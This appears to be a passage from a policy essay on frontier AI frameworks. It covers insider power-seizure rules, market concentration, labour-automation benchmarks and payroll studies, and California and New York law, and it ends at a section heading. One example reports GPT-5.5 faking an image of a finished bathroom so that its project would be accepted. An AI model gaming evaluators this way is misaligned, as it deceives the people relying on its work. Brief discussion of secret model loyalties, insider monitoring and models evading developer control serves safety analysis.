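Anthropic's framework comes closest to describing the problem. Its threshold for automated research covers AI that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Examples of these fields are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now Anthropic tests only AI research, because it is easier to assess and because faster AI progress could soon speed up the other fields.

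"Balance of power" usually refers to countries, but the wording doesn't exclude a company. The difficulty is in the tests for whether a model has crossed the threshold, one of which is whether the pace of progress has doubled. Anthropic clarified in July that the pace has to rise overall, so the test would not be met if AI sped up research just enough to offset a slowdown from other causes. Even then, the company's leaders could come to depend on far fewer people.

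The other test is closer to the worry about coups. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Leaders with such a model would not need their research staff. A model that could replace only nine tenths of them would not meet the test, even though a plotter could find ten loyal people much more easily than a hundred.

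Anthropic recommends that a developer whose model crosses the threshold make a strong case that even malicious insiders could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. The case must account for internal tools that have fewer restrictions than the developer's products, and for the chance that someone modifies a model without permission. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy and controls that stop employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around it.

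No other major framework has a sentence like that, but the sentence leaves some important questions open. Anthropic doesn't specify who would write the internal usage policy, and a chief executive who could change the policy would not need to get around it. Seizing one national government would probably count as a catastrophe under Anthropic's broad definition, but Anthropic doesn't say so. A company that lawfully became indispensable to governments would not break any usage policy, and the same problem arises with gradual disempowerment.

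### Why Anthropic won't commit to it alone

Anthropic puts the limits on insiders among the policy's recommendations for the whole industry. It writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is that less careful rivals would then set the pace, which is also the reason it gives for not promising to pause alone.

This is a respectable reason not to promise a halt, but a much weaker reason not to limit what Anthropic's own staff can do. If the company required two people to approve any removal of a model's safeguards, and sent a record of each case to the Trust, its rivals would gain only the time that employees lost to paperwork. The measure would work without competitors' cooperation, and the promise would depend only on facts that Anthropic controls. An agreement among companies to adopt such limits should also raise fewer antitrust problems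 than an agreement to slow down, since it would not restrict anyone's output.

Anthropic could reply that the recommendation calls for both good record-keeping and a strong argument that no insider, including the engineers with the most access, could cause a catastrophe. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to make that argument, in which case a firm promise might oblige the company to stop after all. This is probably true of the full standard, but it doesn't explain why the company could not commit to the easier parts.

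Anthropic intends to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for trouble, including "concerning behavior by insiders" and training that departs from the public rules for its models. Such a search might catch someone adding a secret loyalty to a model. But Anthropic's safety goals are public targets that it reserves the right to change.

Anthropic has promised to delay its most capable models when it is clearly ahead of competitors. The delay lasts until the company has a strong argument, along the lines of its recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. This could make the limits on insiders nearly binding when the company is far ahead, which is also when its leaders would have the most power to abuse. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it is far enough ahead, and a company that wanted to avoid the obligation could always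 point to a competitor that might be close.

In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its earlier security standard had to protect against. It reasoned that the danger from biological weapons came mostly from large numbers of outside users getting past the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. That reasoning is sound for biological weapons, but one or two of those employees might be enough to seize power.

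### What the companies tell their models

Some of the missing rules exist in documents that shape how models behave. Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have, absolutely bans Claude from helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. The January 2026 version applies this ban to Anthropic as well as its customers. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that such attempts have historically needed, and to refuse as a soldier or an official might.

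This is very close to what the Forethought report recommends, and it covers a danger that the Responsible Scaling Policy addresses mostly through access controls. Its obvious weakness is that the people it most needs to restrain can retrain the model. Developers also have good reasons to keep versions with fewer restrictions, such as the ones OpenAI uses in its capability tests. A rule that exists only in a model's training offers little protection from someone who has the unrestricted version, unless other people can see who is using that version and for what.

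OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, forbids the use of OpenAI's products to manipulate political views. By the end of 2025 it also included a broader promise that OpenAI would not allow its models to be used to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. This promise partly overlaps with the rule for Claude, but it does not specifically mention a seizure of power by the company's own leaders. Google's framework relies on background checks and restricted access, and Meta's has no comparable rule. A worrying finding about the company's own leaders does not trigger a capability threshold in any of these cases.

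### How concentrated the market is

A company may become too powerful just by staying ahead of its rivals, without plotting to. So far, AI companies are small relative to the world economy. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, notes that no company of any kind earns as much as 1% of global GDP, which would be more than $1 trillion a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue was a little over $20 billion at the end of 2025. It and its rivals have grown quickly since, but even five times that amount would be less than 0.1% of global GDP.

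Market shares look more worrying. In December 2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated how businesses split their spending on large language models.

| Supplier | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| These three together | 69% | 88% |

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. For 2025, the squared shares of the three largest suppliers alone total 2,770 (40² + 27² + 21²). Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The shares are rough estimates from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, but the total would stay above 1,800 even if several points moved between the companies.

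The same figures are also the best evidence against entrenchment. OpenAI lost almost half of its share in two years, and the company that overtook it had started with 12%. The market became both more concentrated and more contested, which can happen when a few strong companies take business from everyone else while competing hard with each other. Customers benefit from that competition, but new companies may still be unable to enter the market.

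Computing power is the main reason newcomers struggle. According to figures published in January 2026 by OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, the company's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Revenue was roughly $10 billion a year per gigawatt in both years. A company with more revenue can pay for more chips, which let it train better models and serve more customers, who bring in more revenue. A newcomer has to pay for the chips before it has the customers.

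The owners of the data centres are a small group too. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had just over 60% of the world cloud computing market in late 2025, and all three have invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. A start-up may therefore have to rent computers from a company with a stake in its competitor.

Restricted access could strengthen the leaders further. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its Mythos model first to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. This was a sensible precaution given what the model could do, but it also meant that a private company chose which firms got a head start.

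The extreme version involves AI that improves itself. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 essay, Mark Zuckerberg writes that such a system might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. If its owner started with 5% of the world's AI computing power, that share would then do the work of 500% of the original total, against 95% for everyone else. The owner would control about 84% of the new effective total (500 ÷ 595). A regulator could learn almost nothing about this shift from the previous year's market shares.

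The owner would keep that position only if nobody else made the same discovery. Zuckerberg says that companies copy and absorb each other's innovations within months. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are an example. In January 2025, about four months after OpenAI first showed its o1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which performed about as well as o1 on many tests. A developer can't take back weights it has published, so customers can switch to the published model if their supplier raises prices or cuts them off.

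But competitors copy most easily what they can see. They can question a released model, learn from its answers and read whatever its makers publish. They can do very little of this with a model that a company keeps internal and uses to improve the next one. Open weights also don't remove the need for chips, since a small business can download a very large model and still have to rent a cloud company's computers to run it. Competition has worked well so far against high prices for released models, but there is much less evidence that it would work against a company that kept its best model to itself.

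### Whether safety rules concentrate power

Some of this concentration could come from the safety rules. If testing, safeguards and audits cost a developer $50 million a year, that would be 0.25% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales, but half of revenue for a company with $100 million. Anthropic acknowledges the problem in a footnote to its recommendations, where it asks regulators to spare smaller developers from unnecessary burdens.

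The frameworks can also concentrate capability inside a company. OpenAI cannot sell a model above its High threshold for biology until safeguards are ready, but it may use the model internally under security controls. Its listed safeguards include giving trusted customers stronger capabilities than everyone else, and OpenAI decides whom to trust. Each of these rules makes sense as protection against terrorists, but together they produce the exclusive access that the Forethought report warns about.

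Zuckerberg turns this into a general argument. He writes that one person with a superintelligent lawyer could win in court even when in the wrong, but that justice would be fairer than it is now if everybody had one. Similarly, a single owner of a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if such hackers were widespread, they would be used to find and repair weaknesses. He concludes that the most dangerous course for the balance of power would be for leading companies to train powerful models and keep "them for themselves", however responsible their reasons sound.

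He has identified a gap in the frameworks, which measure the danger of releasing a model far more carefully than the danger of holding it back. But the lawyer example favors his argument, because a court case has a judge and two sides with roughly equal chances to use the same tool. With a pathogen, an attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders need time to detect it, develop a vaccine and manufacture enough for everyone, even if both sides have the same model.

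Meta's chief executive is less confident about biology in the essay. He would mainly limit the production and distribution of harmful materials, speed up the approval of cures, and change strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". Waiting for examples is reasonable with fraud but a poor plan for an engineered pandemic, because the first one could kill more people than all cyberattacks so far.

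He also proposes that AI agents have a private mode in which not even Meta could see what a person was doing. He wants this to protect people from the company and from governments, but it would also make it very difficult to monitor how people use a model. Monitoring is one of the main safeguards that developers rely on to detect attacks. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report that a Meta model had hacked another company days before the essay appeared.

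Meta also has a commercial interest in the philosophy. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* describes the future Zuckerberg imagines as "primarily good for Meta", and the plan does involve billions of people relying on agents that Meta supplies. If the company owns the computers and can change the model, people have access to an agent but only as much control over it as the company allows. Publishing the weights would give them more control, but Zuckerberg promises to release only "some open source models".

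His proposals for government, by contrast, would reduce companies' exclusive access to new models by increasing the government's access. He would give the US government early versions while companies were still training them, along with engineers to help use them, so that it could protect critical systems without delaying the public release. Davidson worries about the government too, because a president could demand models without safeguards and few companies would be in a strong position to refuse.

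A company can share a dangerous capability without publishing the model's weights, however. It could give auditors, security researchers and several public bodies access to the model, so that no single group had it alone. Davidson thinks the best arrangement is probably several competing companies under regulation that requires safety measures and openness about their work. This would keep more of the benefits of competition than a single government project and protect better against misuse than unrestricted release. The companies would also have to tell outsiders about their strongest internal models, a disclosure the frameworks now leave largely to each company's judgement.

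Zuckerberg accepts part of the case against self-regulation. He writes that no one, including him, should be the "sole decision-maker" on how to deploy superintelligence, and says Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and check each model against them. On paper, this goes further than OpenAI's procedure, in which the board steps in only if it chooses to. But Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace the directors. Their new power also concerns releases, but he argues in his essay that the greater danger may be a model that a company never releases.

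## Whether model tests can warn of job losses

The chief executive or board that approves a release needs test results to judge it by. Defenders of a narrow scope doubt that tests could give useful results about job losses, because a developer can test its model but not the employers who decide how to use it. A useful warning would have to come before the jobs were lost and be specific enough to one developer's model for that developer to act on it.

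Researchers measure AI's effect on work in four main ways.

| Measurement | What it records | Available before release? | Specific to one model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task benchmarks | How well a model does samples of paid work | Yes | Yes |
| Exposure scores | Which occupations consist of tasks that AI could speed up | Yes | Rarely |
| Usage records | What customers do with a developer's models | No | To one developer, at least |
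| Payrolls and surveys | How many people have jobs and what they earn | No | No |

The closer a measurement gets to actual jobs, the later it arrives and the less it has to do with any one model.

### Samples of paid work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is one of the best-known benchmarks of this kind. It covers 44 mainly digital occupations, chosen because they earn the most in each of the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from their own work, and a typical task would take an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared unlabelled work from a model and a human expert. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human 47.6% of the time. By April 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

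GDPval leaves out much of what makes office work hard, so its results don't necessarily mean that most office work is about to disappear. The instructions contain everything the model needs, and the model gets one attempt. No task involves talking to a colleague, using a company's own software or drawing heavily on knowledge people pick up on the job. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less context, the models did worse.

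*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test, using 240 projects that freelancers had already completed in fields such as architecture, animination and data analysis. On average, the projects had taken 29 hours and cost $633. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's version. The best agent's work met that standard on 2.5% of projects, even though the test excluded projects that required dealing with other people.

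The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later put the best score on the Remote Labor Index at 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 equalled professionals on 6.3% of the projects in that index, compared with about 85% of the tasks in GDPval. A developer relying on GDPval might have raised the alarm in April, while one relying on the Remote Labor Index might have seen little reason to.

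The lower score is probably a better guide to whether an employer can do without a person. It also helps explain why good models don't replace people at once. The evaluators allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. A client who tried it on every project could spend as much as $950 for each acceptable result ($150 ÷ 0.158), which is more than the average freelancer charged, before paying anyone to sort the good work from the bad. But a sensible client would use the model only where it tends to succeed, and newer models will probably do better.

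Human judging makes the test slow, but automated judging is unreliable so far. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models agreed overall with those of people. The automated judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the score from human judges. For one architectural project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a finished bathroom. A judge had to open the 3D model to see that it didn't contain the bathroom.

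In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on the work of their own employer, the research organisation Epoch AI. In October the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to its employees' work, but Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that those two newer models and four others all failed to meet the employee standard.

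By then, Epoch had dropped one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that step. Hong and colleagues expect that other work will also change little while someone must check and fix the model's output, and will then be handed to the model once it is good enough.

A small improvement in a model's accuracy on each step could sharply increase the share of whole projects it finishes. Suppose a project has 20 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent of each other. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would finish 12% of projects (0.9²⁰). At 95% it would finish 36%, and at 99% it would finish 82%. Real projects are more forgiving, since people can correct mistakes, but a developer watching the score for individual steps could easily miss how close the model was to finishing most projects.

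### Occupations and customers

Exposure scores start from the occupation instead of the model. Researchers list the tasks in a job and judge which of them AI could speed up. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) explains a widely used version based on GPT-4. A task counts fully if the model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do so. If 40% of a claims processor's tasks counted fully and another 40% counted half, the score would be 0.6 (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4).

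A score of 0.6 doesn't mean 60% of claims processors will lose their jobs. An insurer that halves the time per claim might employ half as many processors, or settle claims faster with the same staff. The score also stays the same when a developer releases a new model, unless somebody rates all the tasks again.

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a report for Anthropic, tried to make the scores better reflect how people use AI at work. Its measure, "observed exposure", counts a task only if AI could speed it up and people already use Claude for it at work. It gives uses that hand the task over completely twice the weight of those that keep a person involved. In March, the report found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations since ChatGPT appeared, though TechInformed notes that it found tentative signs of slower hiring of workers aged 22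 to 25.

The usage data come from the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies samples of conversations by their purpose, what they produce and how much the user delegates to Claude. The June report, Anthropic (2026), shows how delegation can change. When people used ordinary chat or Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks, to write a blog post or article, the typical conversation went back and forth 13 times. In Claude Code, which works more independently, the typical session had one human instruction. A similar shift in claims processing or bookkeeping would be a useful early sign of job losses, because an employer is more likely to cut jobs once staff stop supervising each step.

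Anthropic also linked about 9,700 people's survey answers to their Claude usage. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Early-career workers were the most worried about losing their jobs, but the people who delegated the most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. The respondents weren't typical workers. About 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees, and people who find a tool useful are more likely to keep using it.

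The larger problem is that Anthropic can't be certain what job a user has. It also has data only on its own customers. If a bank switched from OpenAI to Claude, Anthropic's records might show a surge in automated banking work even though the bank was automating no more than before.

Patwardhan and colleagues call usage data "lagging indicators", whereas in January Anthropic called its own measures "a leading indicator" of economic effects. The descriptions are compatible because usage data arrive too late to inform the decision to release a model but can arrive before the effects show up in payrolls.

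### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most prominent payroll study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which handles payrolls for US employers. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared how employment in each group had changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

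They found no widespread job losses. Employment grew by about 6% across the sample and 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If both had started at 100, they would now be at 89 and 110, a gap of 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Employers mostly opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them. The gap was widest in occupations where people hand tasks to AI instead of working on them with it. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern from interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, where people described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Unlike payroll data, interviews let researchers ask employers why they stopped hiring, although an employer may prefer to credit new technology than to admit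 that business is bad.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms. Education could also be part of how AI affects employment, since models are good at the kind of knowledge people get from textbooks.

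Meng and Chen make the strongest case for caution. Using government employment records, they compared young workers in industries exposed to AI with young workers elsewhere, and subtracted the same difference for older workers. By the end of 2025, young workers in the exposed industries had fallen behind by about 16%. The same calculation gave about 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and about 18% for 2008–09, and generative AI couldn't have caused either gap.

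The earlier downturns differed in that older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, whereas this time their employment seems to have grown slightly, though that estimate is uncertain. A similar pattern in the past doesn't rule out a new cause. But Meng and Chen got a less stable result from a national household survey. The decline was about 12% in their main comparison but only about 2%, too small to distinguish from chance, when they weighted each combination of occupation, state and month equally.

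Other studies don't settle the question. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) bases the claim in its title on unemployment insurance records, but those records have serious gaps. For several large groups of occupations, California's records show no continuing claimants in more than half of the months. Research that tracks which employers adopted AI avoids some of these problems, but its findings are mixed. Meng and Chen cite an American study that found slower junior hiring at adopting firms and a Danish one that found no decline specific to adoption.

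Researchers also disagree about whether AI is affecting jobs or pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) combine the Anthropic Economic Index with data on 321 occupations. They report slower wage growth in the most exposed occupations and no detectable effect on employment, roughly the reverse of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll data. They estimate that 5.8 million workers are losing a total of $28 billion a year in wages. If lost wages counted as damage, that would already meet the Frontier Model Forum's threshold of tens of billions of dollars, but a single estimate from an investment firm is weak evidence for that conclusion.

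Overall unemployment shows no such signal. Fortune (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued in July that AI had not materially raised it. In May 2025, Dario Amodei had said that AI could push US unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. McCrory's argument doesn't refute that forecast, which runs until 2030.

AI has plausibly made it harder for young people to start in some occupations, but four years after ChatGPT's release, economists still disagree about how much of the decline in their hiring is due to AI. They also can't use payroll data to attribute a share of it to GPT-5.5 or Claude, so a developer that waited for that kind of proof would never act.

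### Between a good score and a lost job

For a model to cause unemployment, it has to do the work well enough, employers have to adopt it, and they then have to need fewer people. Benchmarks address only the first condition, and the differences between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index show that even this condition is uncertain.

Adoption is harder to predict. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread because laws, habits and procedures had to change. AI may spread faster, but employers still have to reorganise their work around it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) examines a company with strong reasons to adopt AI quickly. By August, its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Human attention had become the limit, and even non-technical staff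 would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced. Junior technical positions had become a smaller share of Anthropic's job openings.

At the end of the chain, economists can't always predict even the direction of the effect. Suppose AI doubles the number of claims each processor can handle, and competition forces the insurer to halve what it charges for the service. Employment then depends on how strongly customers respond to the price:

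- If demand rises by 40%, the insurer needs 30% fewer processors (1.4 ÷ 2 = 0.7).
- If demand doubles, it needs the same number.
- If demand rises to 2.8 times its old level, it needs 40% more (2.8 ÷ 2 = 1.4).

Job losses look most likely in car insurance claims processing, because people don't crash more often when claims become cheaper to process. Demand for software might well grow much more as it gets cheaper. A model could therefore have the same benchmark score in both fields, yet reduce employment in claims processing and increase it in software.

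Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* reflects this uncertainty by asking readers to estimate separately how capable AI will be by 2030 and how extensively people will use it. In its model, unemployment stays within the historical range even if AI roughly doubles economic growth. Knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer only in scenarios where the economy grows faster than it ever has. Those results depend on the model's assumptions, but they show why no one can forecast unemployment from a capability test alone.

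### The same uncertainty in weapons tests

Tests for biological and cyber risks also measure something well short of real harm. A terrorist still needs materials, and a model that can break into a test network may fail against a company with alert defenders. The scores can be unreliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks for OpenAI in June, the result depended heavily on choices METR made in its analysis.

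OpenAI acts on uncertain evidence of harm. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High risk in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and describes safeguards adapted to each. The company did not wait for someone to carry out an attack, so uncertainty about the last steps before harm is not enough to rule out a test for jobs.

A developer could predict how a release will affect employment, check the prediction against the figures governments publish every month, and improve its method. Researchers can't calibrate tests for AI-designed pathogens this way, because they have no comparable data on deadly attacks.

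The disadvantages of using model tests to warn of job losses outweigh the advantages. Better help with pathogens makes an attack more likely, other things being equal, but better help with office work can raise or lower employment. A single model could be enough for an attack, while job losses add up across many models and employers. A false alarm also does much more harm if it leads a developer to withhold a useful model than if it only adds a few unnecessary refusals.

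This last difference is a reason for milder responses to warnings about jobs, but not for having no response. OpenAI's April announcement shows that the company uses the two kinds of result differently. OpenAI applied stricter filters because of GPT-5.5's cyber rating, but listed the model's 84.9% score on GDPval among the reasons to buy it.

A company can also stop publishing a test result it uses only for marketing. In September OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra probably marked the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that can outperform people "at most economically valuable work", as Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. Yet the company gave no GDPval result for the model, according to EconoTimes (2026). OpenAI may have had good reasons, since a benchmark becomes less useful as models approach the top score. But if a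 safety framework had required a test of economic work, OpenAI would have had to publish a result or explain what had replaced the test.

### An illustrative threshold

Published proposals include some elements of a labour threshold. Anthropic's plan for lawmakers sets triggers at different levels of unemployment, Hazra and colleagues recommend support for displaced workers, and the World Internet Conference calls for long-term monitoring of gradual harms. The table combines these ideas with the measurements above to illustrate a possible threshold, and its trigger levels are only examples.

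| When | Indicator | Trigger | Response by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Share of complete freelance projects that human judges accept | Twice the rate of the best model already on sale | Three months' notice to labour ministries, with results by type of work |
| After release | Share of work sessions in which customers hand over a whole task | The share doubles within a year in any large occupation | Publish the data and give independent researchers access |
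| Once effects appear | Unemployment in the most exposed occupations, compared with the least exposed | The gap widens by two percentage points | Pay a fixed share of revenue into a fund for workers |

More expensive responses require stronger evidence. A benchmark score is enough to justify a letter to a ministry, but payments require signs that people are out of work.

Whether the first trigger applied could depend on which earlier models had been tested. Fable 5 scored 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, 1.9 times the score of Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8, so it would narrowly have missed the trigger. The Center for AI Safety published both results together, and the best score before then was 4.2%. If nobody had tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 would easily have met the trigger. The framework would have to specify who runs the comparison and which models it must include.

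The unemployment trigger is hard to game but slow. According to Blockchain News, Massenkoff and McCrory's method can detect an extra rise of about one percentage point among exposed workers, so it would pick up a doubling from 3% to 6%. Setting the trigger at a two-point rise leaves some room for error. But if the exposed group contained a quarter of the roughly 160 million US workers, or 40 million people, 800,000 more of them would be unemployed before the developer had to pay anything.

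The unemployment rate could also miss the people who seem most affected so far. Someone who can't find a first job may stay at university or take work in a café, and then doesn't count as unemployed. An alternative is the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which has regularly updated payroll figures by age and exposure. A trigger based on the gap for young workers would react sooner, but ordinary recessions would also set it off. Meng and Chen's historical figures suggest that a trigger at 15% would have gone off after 2001 and after 2008. To reduce false alarms, a developer could also require that its own usage data show a rise in automation in the same occupations.

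### What one company could do

The World Internet Conference recommends dividing responsibilities according to what each party controls and knows. A developer knows its test results before anyone else and controls its usage data, so it could give early notice of the results and publish usage figures without its competitors' agreement. Neither measure would reduce its sales much. Early notice would help only if a ministry used the time to prepare, for example by planning for more benefit claims or looking closely at the occupations where the model did well.

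Staged release is less promising for protecting jobs than for cybersecurity, where defenders can use a head start to repair weaknesses. Workers can't protect themselves in a comparable way in three months. If the first customers are insurers, they start automating before their competitors. A limited release could still be useful as an experiment if the developer chose a few employers of different kinds and let independent economists follow their hiring. It would produce results about a single model in real workplaces, which no current benchmark or payroll study does.

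Delaying a model's release would usually do little for workers. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval, but if OpenAI had withheld it in April, customers could still have used its predecessor, GPT-5.4, which scored 83.0%, or Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 80.3%. An employer ready to cut jobs with GPT-5.5 would probably have gone ahead with one of those models.

Fable 5 was a better candidate for delay. Its 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index was two and a half times GPT-5.5's score, so customers couldn't have bought a comparable model from OpenAI. But the lead may not have lasted long, since Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were level on Epoch's tasks by October. A delay of a few months might have preserved some jobs for that long, and it would have been most useful if a government had needed the time to set up a support scheme.

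A company could also pay into a fund, which wouldn't require anyone to prove whose model replaced which worker. A developer with $20 billion in revenue that contributed 0.5% of it would pay $100 million a year. The training programmes that Anthropic reviewed cost about $13,000 a place, so this would train some 7,700 people and bring perhaps 150 to 230 more of them into work. Wage insurance might do more. If it covered half of a $15,000 drop in annual pay, the same money would support about 13,000 people for a year. But the $100 million would come to $125 each if it were shared among the 800,000 unemployed workers in the example above.

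A fund for displaced workers would normally pay people who can show that they had a job and lost it. If the payroll evidence is right, many of the people AI has affected so far are in their early twenties and never got the job. To reach them, the fund would have to pay employers to take on trainees in occupations where hiring had fallen, even without proof that AI was the cause.

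## Whether governments cover what the frameworks omit

One company's fund can help only a little, and defenders of a narrow scope expect governments to handle most of what the frameworks omit. A government can widen the list of dangers that developers must assess, or it can regulate employers, markets and company leaders directly. Legislators have mostly kept to the companies' own list, so protection against the omitted dangers depends heavily on older laws about redundancy and competition.

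### A catastrophe under Californian law

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers to publish a framework and follow it if they have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company sets its own thresholds, but the law specifies which risks it must address.

A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. All of that harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

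- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a bank buys a new model and dismisses 15,000 people on the same morning, each of whom earned $80,000 a year. Over the next year they lose $1.2 billion in pay, which exceeds the law's threshold. The law still wouldn't treat this as a catastrophic risk, because wages that nobody has earned yet aren't normally property, even though the law counts intangible property. A model that processes loan applications as the bank intended also does nothing on the law's list. Most real job losses would fail the single-incident test too, because they would come from thousands of employers over several years.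 Under OpenAI's older definition, which included "economic damage", one could at least argue that lost wages counted.

Market concentration falls outside the law for similar reasons. The law comes closer to covering the plot by the chief executive with an unreleased model, because breaking into officials' accounts is a cyberattack and blackmail is a form of extortion. But it covers these acts only when the model performs them with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and the executive supervises the model. A model that worked alone for days on a vague instruction might meet that condition. Even then, the plot would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property losses, which a quiet seizure of power might not do.

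Other parts of SB 53 would help more against such a plot. Developers must assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and they normally have to send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months. The law also protects whistleblowers, which makes it more likely that staff would report a plotter to the authorities. However, the summaries need only cover risks that meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk, so they could omit an executive's growing hold over officials.

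A company could add job losses to its framework voluntarily, but SB 53 gives it little reason to. The law defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so a section on employment would probably not be legally binding. If a court decided that it was, the company would risk penalties that competitors without such a section would not. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update certain definitions, including which developers count as large, but the definition of "catastrophic risk" is not one of them.

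Critics complain that legislators copy the companies' list, and that is hard to dispute in the case of SB 53. In the law's findings, California describes frameworks as something that major developers "have already voluntarily established", and it tells developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". OpenAI has since borrowed from the law in turn, using almost the same figures for severe harm in its Frontier Governance Framework. But passing a law about catastrophes doesn't mean the legislature has decided that nothing else matters, and SB 53 doesn't stop California from regulating layoffs.

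### New York's version

New York at first set a slightly different threshold. The RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, defined "critical harm" as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The state amended the act in March 2026, before it took effect. The act now uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Job losses therefore fall outside New York's definition for the same reasons.

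The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and delayed enforcement until January 2027. A $1 million fine would affect a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue mainly through publicity, since the developer takes in that amount about every 26 minutes.

New York did add one requirement that bears on developers' power: large developers must file a statement every two years that identifies their owners. A privately held company has to list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, but a publicly traded one only has to list owners of 50% or more. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta but owns far less than half of the company, so he might not appear in its statement. US securities law already makes most holders of more than 5% of a public company disclose their stakes. The state also can't learn from a list of owners who can use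 a developer's strongest model, or for what.

### How Europe's list changed

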